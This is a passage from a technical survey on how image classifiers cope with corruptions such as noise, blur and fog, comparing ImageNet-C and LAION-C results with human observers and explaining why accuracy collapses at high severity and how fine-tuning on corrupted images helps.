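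The scores for the two covering distortions also need some caution. For one large vision transformer, the main results give 64.4% on geometric shapes, but the published level-by-level figures average only about 12%. The two sets of figures also disagree on stickers. Without these two distortions, EVA02 would still outscore the best observers, averaging 70.9% on the other four compared with their 63.9%, but its lead would come entirely from the checkerboard and vertical lines.

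### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on completely different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong ($p_{\text{obs}}$) with how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies ($p_{\text{exp}}$):

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

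On LAION-C, scores for how closely models' errors match people's reached only about 0.45. A score of 1 means that a model and a person fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than chance would predict. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

Low error consistency scores are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than they appear to be, because two observers with very different accuracies can never score highly (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*). On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, for example, the best model got 98.6% right and the average person 53.1%. Even if people had failed on every picture that the model got wrong, the score over all five severity levels would be only about 0.03. Each LAION-C participant also saw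 different pictures, so there is no measure of how far people agreed with one another.

The 2021 experiments provide better evidence, because Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to several people. People's errors matched other people's errors more closely than they matched the models' errors. Klein and colleagues reanalysed those answers by resampling them thousands of times, and the gap between people and models remained. The differences between individual models were mostly too small to be reliable. With 400 pictures, the uncertainty in a single error consistency score spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers from each observer, and pictures hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

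### Whether ImageNet-C is still unfamiliar

Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they believe ImageNet-C no longer properly tests models trained on web images. The noise and blur in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The web, however, is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on web images may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from similar images.

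Pictures resembling all four families of ImageNet-C corruption were easy to find in a search of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. Models that use this collection have therefore probably been trained on such pictures, but the search doesn't establish how common the pictures are or how much they help.

The accuracy curves are harder to interpret. Modern models' accuracy stays near or above 60% on ImageNet-C and drops little as severity rises, but it falls steeply on LAION-C. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy could mean either that a model generalises well or that the test is familiar to it. The steep fall is also partly a result of the test's design, because they chose the LAION-C severity levels so that accuracy would reach chance.

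Much of the difference may be because LAION-C is harder. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, so web training should not have made either test familiar. It scored 19.9% on LAION-C with 16 possible answers, while a similar ResNet-50 in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests averaged 48.6% on ImageNet-C-style images with 1,000 possible answers.

Li and colleagues also compared the datasets using FID, a score based on the average and spread of the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, and between LAION and LAION-C it was about 70. This supports their claim that LAION-C is less like web images than ImageNet-C is, but there is no threshold below which a dataset counts as familiar. LAION-C's narrow range of objects could also have increased its distance from LAION, unless the ImageNet-C images in the comparison were limited in the same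 way.

Exposure is probably not the whole explanation, because models trained only on ImageNet have also improved greatly on ImageNet-C. In Wang and colleagues' survey, two of these models, MaxViT and VOLO-D5, had lower mCEs than a large transformer pre-trained on two billion LAION images.

The other reason comes from LAION-C itself. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two tests had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there are no ties, the model that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C in about 83% of pairs. Whatever makes models good at ImageNet-C therefore seems to carry over, at least partly, to distortions they are unlikely to have seen.

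Even LAION-C may be more familiar to some models than to others. The EVA models were trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this could help them with LAION-C's stickers and geometric shapes. A more direct test of exposure would be to remove the blurred and noisy images from a web dataset, retrain a model on the rest and measure how much its accuracy on ImageNet-C falls.

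### Severity levels based on human perception

Because ImageNet-C's severity levels aren't comparable across corruption types, some researchers have tried to define severity by its effect on people instead.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured corruption on a continuous scale from 0 (no visible change) to 1 (all visual information lost), using a formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, the benchmark's five severity levels covered only 33% to 59% of the scale. Its Gaussian noise images covered almost none of the milder half.

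These gaps affected comparisons between models. Two versions of a ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one did better when the researchers averaged over the whole scale.

One online study collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures from 7,718 participants, using 14 corruption types. None of the 21 models tested matched human accuracy over the full range of severity, and the gap was largest for blur. The standard was strict, since a model had to equal people at every point on the severity scale, and this may explain the apparent conflict with the laboratory studies. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models beat people above 0.85 on that scale.

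The scale is still only an estimate of difficulty. If it measured difficulty exactly, people's accuracy would fall at the same point on the scale for every corruption. Their accuracy followed similar curves for the different kinds of noise and for most kinds of blur, but clearly different curves for other corruptions.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, based severity directly on human accuracy. They converted each accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

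$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where $\bar l$ is the average logit and $s$ is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. With their values of 2.14 and 0.28 for undistorted pictures, a human accuracy of 80% gives a score of about −2.7, and 50% gives about −7.6.

Xu and colleagues used the answers from the 2021 experiments to sort the distortions into four groups, from almost no effect to chance-level accuracy. People did better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving out the hardest group when comparing errors, because little meaningful agreement is left to measure.

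Which of the 31 models made the most human-like errors depended on the strength of the distortion. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks' errors were closer to people's than vision transformers' were, but the order reversed under stronger distortion. Models trained on both images and text matched people's errors well at both levels.

*DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can identify distortions, spaces its severity levels evenly by how degraded the images look. For 25 of its distortion types, online and laboratory ratings of quality agreed closely (rank correlation 0.923). This scale is useful for comparing corruptions, but an image can look worse without being harder to recognise. Difficulty for humans also doesn't always predict difficulty for models, as the luminance checkerboard shows.

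### Limits of the human comparisons

The 16 categories make the task much easier than ordinary ImageNet classification. Blur can hide a dog's breed while leaving it obviously a dog, so the human scores can't be compared directly with 1,000-class accuracies on ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that people might do better with more than 200 milliseconds of viewing time, so a model that beats them at that duration may not beat people who can look for longer.

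The choice of pictures can also affect whether people or models seem to perform better. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment that cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. The final small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and the models' by only 14. When researchers instead chose pictures based on a neural network's performance, the network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small amount.

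The laboratory samples are small and mostly made up of students. In 2018, one observer was also an author. Geirhos and colleagues defend small samples on the grounds that each person gives many answers under controlled conditions, with a calibrated screen and a fixed viewing distance. That makes each person's results more precise, but a small sample can't establish how much accuracy varies in the wider population. Shen and colleagues' online experiment tested far more people but had less control over their screens and attention.

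Some newer comparisons reuse human data from earlier studies. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares 18 networks with human answers from two public collections, one from the 2021 experiments. Xu and colleagues also used the 2021 answers, so any peculiarities of those 90 observers could affect all three studies.

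## Why accuracy collapses at high severity

At severity 5, some classifiers lose most of their accuracy on clean images. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies 90.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 37.9% under the strongest Gaussian noise. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) tested the same model on 5,000 ImageNet-C images at severity 5 and measured 38.1% accuracy under weather corruptions and 11.9% under noise. Even 11.9% is over a hundred times the accuracy of random guessing, so the collapse was not complete.

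Accuracy can collapse at high severity for several reasons, which can act together. The object may no longer be visible in the image, or noise may push the image across the boundary between two classes. The corruption may also disrupt the network's internal scaling or damage the details that the network relies on. The test itself may also be faulty.

### Lost information

A corruption can turn two different photographs into the same image, and then no classifier can tell them apart. At level 5, the contrast corruption keeps 5% of the original contrast. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so a photograph that used all of them ends up with about 13. Differences smaller than one step are permanently lost, but most outlines survive, and stretching the contrast would make them clear again. Strong noise is harder to reverse because the random value each pixel received is unknown.

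For a corruption $c$, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$a^{*}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y\mid c(x))\big]$$

where $P(y\mid c(x))$ is the probability that label $y$ is correct, given the corrupted image. The gap between 100% and $a^{*}$ is due to information that the image doesn't contain. The gap between $a^{*}$ and a model's accuracy is the model's own failure.

Nobody can calculate $a^{*}$ for real photographs, but if a person or another network scores higher than the model, the model missed usable information. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests at severity 5, BEiTv2-B was 31.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50, so at least that much of ResNet-50's 52.3-point loss was avoidable, allowing for small differences between the random samples of images. A network also missed usable information if its own accuracy rises after training on severe distortions or after researchers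 replace its stored statistics.

A corrupted image may still contain enough information to classify it, even if no known person or model can do so. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. The networks classified over 30% correctly when the filter left only blobs of colour, and over 50% when it left only fine detail that people can barely see.

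Results from training on noise are just as hard to interpret. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of standard deviation up to 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean test images. This shows only that at least 77.5% accuracy is possible on such noisy images. The noise may have destroyed information needed to classify the rest, or the network may have memorised its training images without learning a general rule.

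A network can also discard useful information before its last layer. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, attached a small classifier to each of the 12 layers of a DINOv2 transformer. On ImageNet, at least one earlier layer's classifier was correct for 18% of the images that the last layer's classifier got wrong. Across 16 datasets, this share ranged from 18% to 76%.

The higher figures may be partly due to chance, because an image counts as recovered if any of 11 earlier layers classifies it correctly. Eleven random guesses would include the right class about 69% of the time with ten classes, but only about 1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000, so the ImageNet result is the most convincing. All of these results come from ordinary test sets, so the experiment would have to be repeated on severity-5 images to show how much of the collapse happens this way.

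### Distance to the decision boundary

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a decision boundary is a surface in that space where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the clean image. Gaussian noise adds a vector $\eta$ with $n$ independent entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $w$ is the unit vector pointing from the clean image straight toward the boundary, the noisy image crosses the boundary when $w\cdot\eta>d$.

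The product $w\cdot\eta=\sum_i w_i\eta_i$ is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\sigma^2$, because $w$ has length 1. The error rate is therefore

$$P(w\cdot\eta>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives the same relation solved for the distance, $d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{error})$.

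The table applies the formula to the five ImageNet-C noise levels, with $d=0.3$. The last row is for an image with ten such boundaries in perpendicular directions. The image is still classified correctly only if the noise pushes it across none of them, so its error is $1-(1-\Phi(-d/\sigma))^{10}$.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
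| Error, one boundary | 0.01% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 21.5% |
| Error, ten boundaries | 0.1% | 6% | 39% | 73% | 91% |

Errors can appear suddenly as noise increases. Between levels 1 and 2, the noise grows by a factor of 1.5, while the error with one decision boundary grows about 70-fold.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so a typical level 5 noise vector has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}\approx147$. That is almost 500 times the assumed distance of 0.3 to the boundary, but nearly all of the noise points in directions that don't lead there.

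The same paper tested the formula on trained networks. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest misclassified point. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that point was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. These tests used error rates of 1% or less, so they support the formula for the onset of errors but provide little evidence about the collapse in accuracy at high severity.

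A single flat boundary can't make accuracy collapse. As $\sigma$ grows, the error rate $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ rises only towards $\Phi(0)$, which is 50%, so at least half of the noisy images stay on the correct side. Ten boundaries can push the error much higher, but they would spread the wrong answers over up to ten classes. Under severe noise, networks' predictions are often concentrated in just a few classes, as with ResNet-152's "bottle" answers.

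A push in a shared direction would explain this better. If a corruption scatters images at random and also moves each one a distance $m$ towards the same boundary, the error becomes $\Phi((m-d)/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the original distance to the boundary and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scatter. The error exceeds 50% when $m$ is larger than $d$. Gaussian noise averages to zero in the pixels, but the network's processing can turn it into a consistent shift.

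The formula also assumes random noise, so it doesn't apply to blur or fog, and it implies that more noise always means more errors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found a related exception in the loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers, which training reduces). For a network trained only on images with a noise level of 0.05, the loss was lowest just below that level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise.

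### Shifted internal statistics

Batch normalisation rescales each activation $a$, the output of one detector inside the network, to keep it in a predictable range:

$$\hat a=\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{v}}$$

During training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored values estimated from its training images. If those images were clean, the stored values may not match those of corrupted images.

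In this invented example, a detector measures edge strength, with a stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 4. It responds to three pictures, of a dog, a car and a chair. Reducing the contrast to 10%, as at level 4, cuts each response to a tenth. The noise creates false edges of strength 20, which combine with a real edge of strength $a$ to give $\sqrt{a^2+20^2}$.

| Image version | Responses (dog, car, chair) | Mean | Rescaled with stored values | Rescaled with their own mean and spread |
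|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 10, 14 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Low contrast | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 1 | −2.35, −2.25, −2.15 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Noisy | 20.9, 22.4, 24.4 | 22.6 | 2.7, 3.1, 3.6 | −0.9, −0.1, 1.0 |

Many networks then set negative values to 0. Under low contrast, all three pictures would give 0, so this detector could no longer distinguish them. Under noise, all three give values around 3, well above the highest clean value. The last column shows that most of the difference between the pictures remained, but on the wrong scale.

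When many detectors shift together, which the flat-boundary formula doesn't account for, unrelated images start to look alike to the classifier. Suppose two images produce the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two detectors. Their cosine similarity is 0, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding 3 to every value gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The last layer computes class scores as weighted sums of such values, so it tends to assign both images the same class.

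In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the mean and variance in a ResNet-50 differed more between clean and noisy batches than between two clean batches. Features of clean and noisy images became less similar with each increase in severity, but replacing the stored normalization statistics with statistics from noisy images made them more similar at all five levels.

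Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how far the means and variances of corrupted images were from the stored ones, averaged over all layers of the network. Larger distances correlated with higher error. This correlation persisted after they replaced the stored values, so the distance may partly reflect the strength of the corruption, not only the harm done by outdated statistics.

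Networks without batch normalisation are a better test of how much this mechanism matters. Schneider and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 76.7%, with two versions of it. One used group normalisation, which calculates statistics from each image separately, and had an mCE of 72.4%. The other had no normalisation layers, relied on carefully chosen starting weights, and had an mCE of 72.0%. For the larger ResNet-101, the improvement was only about 1 point. Stored statistics therefore can't be the main reason for the ordinary networks' errors, although replacing them recovers some accuracy.

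### Feature collapse in transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance from each image's own activations. They therefore have no stored mean or variance to become outdated, but corruption still makes their features more alike.

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) studied the embeddings that CLIP's image encoder produces, which are the lists of numbers that CLIP compares with the embedding of each class name. It measured the variance between classes (how far apart the class averages lie) and within classes (how much images of the same class differ). Both fell as severity rose, for all 15 corruption types. Over 76 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the variance between classes and 0.86 with the variance within them.

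Their explanation starts from the fact that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so whatever the corruption adds takes up room that class information would otherwise have. In a simplified model with two classes, the variance between classes is

$$V=\frac{A}{A+B+s^2K}$$

where $A$ is the strength of the class information, $B$ that of irrelevant detail such as the background, $K$ that of the corruption and $s$ its severity. With $A=4$, $B=6$ and $K=3$, $V$ falls from 0.40 without corruption to 0.31, 0.18 and 0.11 as $s$ rises from 1 to 3. (This $s$ is a continuous strength, not an ImageNet-C level.)

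Shrinking the differences between classes could leave the order of their scores unchanged, so an answer becomes wrong only if something also favours one class over the others. Kang and Guo point to the direction that all the compressed embeddings share. That direction is bound to lie closer to some class names than to others, and the closest one gains an advantage on every image.

Strong compression of image embeddings can provably make a classifier give every image the same label. This happens if every embedding lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a shared direction, and one class name's cosine similarity to that direction is higher than every other's by more than $2\varepsilon$.

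They also measured the compression as the average cosine similarity between embeddings. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 on clean images and 0.92 under severity-5 Gaussian noise. Across the 15 corruption types, similarity was lowest for weather and most kinds of blur (0.82 to 0.85) and highest for noise (0.90 to 0.92). The correlation between compression and loss of accuracy was 0.91. Corruption also compressed the features of six other CLIP-style models, including convolutional ones, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

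Even the strongest measured compression seems too weak for the proof to apply. With an average similarity of 0.92, a typical embedding lies about 0.29 from the shared direction, so the favoured class would need a lead of almost 0.6, but CLIP's similarity scores for competing class names usually differ by far less. The proof describes an extreme case, and the measurements are better evidence of what happens on real images. The cases that Kang and Guo count as collapse, where more than half of the images are assigned to one class, come from models that were being adapted to the test images.

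In related work on networks trained on ordinary labels, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the signals in later layers grew weaker as inputs became less like the training data. The output then depended mostly on the network's biases, which are constants it adds whatever the image is. As a result, the output moved towards the class frequencies in the training data, which are the best guess without seeing the image. This happened on CIFAR-10-C and several other datasets, but not for adversarial inputs.

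A nearly uniform output can still produce the same answer every time. With ten classes, a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 10.4% and every other class just under 10% for every image will always answer "cat". Weakening signals can't explain every case, because the networks in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study became more certain again at some of the higher noise levels.

### Fine detail and spatial frequency

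A Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as fur. Yin and colleagues subtracted clean images from their corrupted versions and measured the frequencies in the difference.

- **Noise** is equally strong at all frequencies. In a typical photograph, the waves get weaker roughly in proportion to their frequency, so noise drowns out the finest detail first. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is almost five times stronger at level 5 than at level 1. The frequency above which it hides the picture is therefore almost five times lower.
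- **Blur** weakens the high-frequency waves instead of covering them up.
- **Low contrast** weakens every wave by the same factor. If a share $k$ of the contrast remains, the change is $-(1-k)(x-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average brightness. It has the same mix of frequencies as the picture itself, which is mostly low.
- **Fog** adds broad pale patches, which are also mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues tested how sensitive networks are to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and plotting the error for each frequency on a heat map. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some single waves cut accuracy to below 30%, even though these waves were weaker overall than typical level 1 Gaussian noise.

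They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three variants. One was trained on images with added Gaussian noise. In the other two, an input filter removed either high or low frequencies during both training and testing. The table shows their accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severity levels. The researchers applied the corruptions directly instead of using the benchmark's JPEG files.

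| Images | Ordinary | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| Defocus blur | 50% | 53% | 58% | 44% |
| Glass blur | 42% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% |

Training with noise makes a network less sensitive to fine detail (high frequencies) and more dependent on broad patterns (low frequencies). That helps with noise and blur but hurts when fog or low contrast changes the broad patterns. The filter results support this explanation, because filters change which frequencies reach the network without adding noisy training images. Removing high frequencies helped and hurt on the same types of corruption as training with noise, and removing low frequencies had the opposite effect.

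Frequency alone can't explain the collapse. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise added to its training images, matching the noise to fog's average strength at every frequency. Accuracy on severity-5 fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs contain so much low-frequency information. Fog also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, which added noise doesn't imitate.

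An older version of this idea is that convolutional networks rely on texture, such as fur or bark, which corruption easily spoils. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this by removing one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture but left the edges. It kept only 28% when they cut pictures into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

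Corruption may therefore reduce accuracy more by damaging small shapes and edges than by damaging texture. Noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones, so both would harm a network that depends on edges. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, so this weakness isn't built into the architecture. Shuffling also cuts each picture into 36 pieces with artificial borders, which could cause some of the accuracy loss.

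Transformers may depend less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, gradually blended one frequency range of an image into another image and measured how much CLIP's scores changed. CLIP's ViT-B/16 was 3.2 times as sensitive to low frequencies as to high ones. The ratio was 1.6 for its ResNet-50 and 0.6 for its ResNet-101.

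These ratios don't predict which model is more robust. ResNet-101 relies most on high frequencies, but in Kang and Guo's tests it averaged 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, compared with 35.1% for ResNet-50. The comparison is approximate because Chang and colleagues had fine-tuned their models and Kang and Guo had not.

### Measurement faults

Accuracy can also appear to collapse because of the test files or the program that reads them. The JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's released files can have a surprisingly large effect. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that an Inception network, an older convolutional design, trained with Gaussian noise got 57% right at severity 5 on images with Gaussian noise added directly, but only 10% right on the released files. People can barely see the difference between the two sets of images.

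This fault affects some models more than others. Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, the released files lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but lowered an ordinary Inception network's accuracy only from 40.3% to 36.6%. The choice of files can therefore change both the overall scores and how much a training method seems to help.

Preprocessing errors can also distort measured accuracy. The usual ImageNet routine resizes each picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 area. ImageNet-C images are already cropped, as Schneider and colleagues note, so repeating the routine would cut away another 23% of each picture. Wrong colour scaling or a mismatched list of class names can lower accuracy far more. Leaving batch normalisation in training mode can make a model look too robust, because the network then uses statistics from the corrupted test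 batch.

Running the same program on clean images will reveal many of these mistakes, since a wrong class list ruins accuracy on clean images too. It won't reveal the effect of the extra JPEG compression, which only the corrupted files have. Researchers can check for that by applying the corruption themselves and comparing the model's accuracy with and without saving the images as JPEGs.

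## Fine-tuning on corrupted images

A classifier may fail on blurred or noisy photographs because it never trained on any. One remedy is to corrupt some labelled images and train the network further on them. Comparing the same network before and after this fine-tuning gives better evidence of what caused a change in robustness than comparing published models.

Higher accuracy on the corruption used in training shows only that the network can learn that corruption. General robustness also requires higher accuracy on unseen corruptions, without a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

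### Early work on blur and noise

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports that fine-tuning for three epochs (passes through the training images) on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur. The blurred images therefore still contained most of the information the network needed. Training on images blurred by camera shake also helped somewhat with defocused images and moving subjects.

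Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with random amounts of motion blur, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. The error on images distorted in the same way fell from 53.1% to 47.7%, while the clean error stayed at 42.9%, so fine-tuning recovered about half of the accuracy lost to distortion. The noise was very mild, with a standard deviation of at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 20 at ImageNet-C's lowest severity.

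Zhou and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, fine-tuning the first three layers worked about as well as fine-tuning them all. Early layers detect edges and textures, so it makes sense that they need the most adjustment. Networks trained from scratch on the distorted images did better than the fine-tuned ones under strong distortion, but the comparison favoured them because fine-tuning used a hundredth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and fewer epochs.

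In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used much stronger distortions. Their noise had a standard deviation of up to 100, about the same as severity 5 on ImageNet-C, and their Gaussian blur went up to 10 pixels. They started from a pre-trained VGG16 and distorted half the images in each batch. The table shows accuracy averaged over the distortion levels for 50 ImageNet classes.

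| Training images | Accuracy on noise | Accuracy on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52% | 28% |
| Clean and noisy | 77% | 30% |
| Clean and blurred | 49% | 67% |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 77% | 63% |
| Combination of the first three networks | 78% | 68% |

Training on one distortion did little to improve accuracy on the other. Noise training raised accuracy on noise by 25 points and on blur by 2, while blur training raised accuracy on blur by 39 points and lowered it on noise by 3. Results were similar on three other datasets, where noise training changed accuracy on blur by −1 to +5 points. A network trained on both distortions did nearly as well on each as the networks trained on only one, so it had enough capacity to learn both.

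The last row of the table shows a system in which a small extra network decides how much weight to give each specialist for each image. Dodge and Karam tried to shrink this system by having the specialists share layers. Sharing only the late layers worked well. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, this version averaged 77% accuracy over noise and blur, while one of similar size that shared the early layers averaged 60%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the early layers matter most.

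### Training from scratch on one distortion

Geirhos and colleagues ran a harsher test of transfer as part of their 2018 comparison of neural networks with people. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights, rather than fine-tuning them, on distorted photographs in 16 categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet. For each training image, they picked a distortion strength at random from the levels used in the test.

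Every network far outperformed the human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise either.

Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to unseen noise. Two further networks were trained on eight kinds of image at once, including ordinary colour photographs, with one of the two noises left out. They reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise reached over 70%.

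Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched, so a network could learn to ignore pure black and white dots and rely on the unchanged pixels. That strategy would be useless against uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The experiments do not test this explanation, but it would explain why two distortions that look alike to people can require different solutions from a network.

### Noise training that transfers

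Rusak and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in 2020. They fine-tuned a standard pre-trained ResNet-50 for 30 to 90 epochs, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's severity 5 (0.38).

The table compares this network with four others, one of which was trained on the five noise strengths used in ImageNet-C. The last two columns show adversarial noise training and ordinary adversarial training, both explained below. Accuracies on individual corruptions are averages over the five severity levels.

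| Test images | Ordinary | Noise at ImageNet-C strengths | Noise of 0.5 | Adversarial noise | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 60.5% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 51.1% | 29.1% |
| The 12 without noise | 42.3% | 45.2% | 47.1% | 47.7% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 67% | 58% | 65% | 21% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
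| Glass blur | 27% | 33% | 38% | 37% | 31% |
| Fog | 46% | 45% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% | 43% | 8% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| JPEG | 53% | 60% | 62% | 62% | 56% |

Fine-tuning with noise of 0.5 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. About 60% of the improvement came from the three noise types, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. Accuracy on the other 12 types rose by 4.8 points, which is a fairer measure of robustness to unseen corruptions.

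That gain varied by corruption type. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points on defocus blur, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, but did not improve on contrast and fell slightly on fog. Yin and colleagues found much the same pattern in their network trained with noise.

Training with noise at the strengths used in ImageNet-C gave 67% accuracy on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for training with noise of 0.5, but it transferred less well to the other corruptions. A method tuned for the corruption it trains on may therefore be a poor choice for unseen ones. Rusak and colleagues chose 0.5 based on accuracy on ImageNet-C, so the results for that setting are probably slightly too high.

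They also trained a network on speckle noise, in which the random changes are larger in brighter areas. Speckle noise is not among the 15 main types, yet ten epochs of training on it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55% and on impulse noise from 24% to 49%. Impulse noise is much like salt-and-pepper noise, so the impulse noise result conflicts most directly with the failures that Geirhos and colleagues found.

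### Adversarial noise training

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed Gaussian noise with noise designed to be as harmful as possible. A small second network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise. It trains to raise the classifier's error while the classifier trains to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_\phi),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \|\delta_\phi\|_2=\epsilon$$

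Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the classifier and the generator, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta_\phi$ is the generated noise. The noise must have a fixed length $\epsilon$, or the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger. The generator treats every pixel separately, so it can't produce shapes or patterns.

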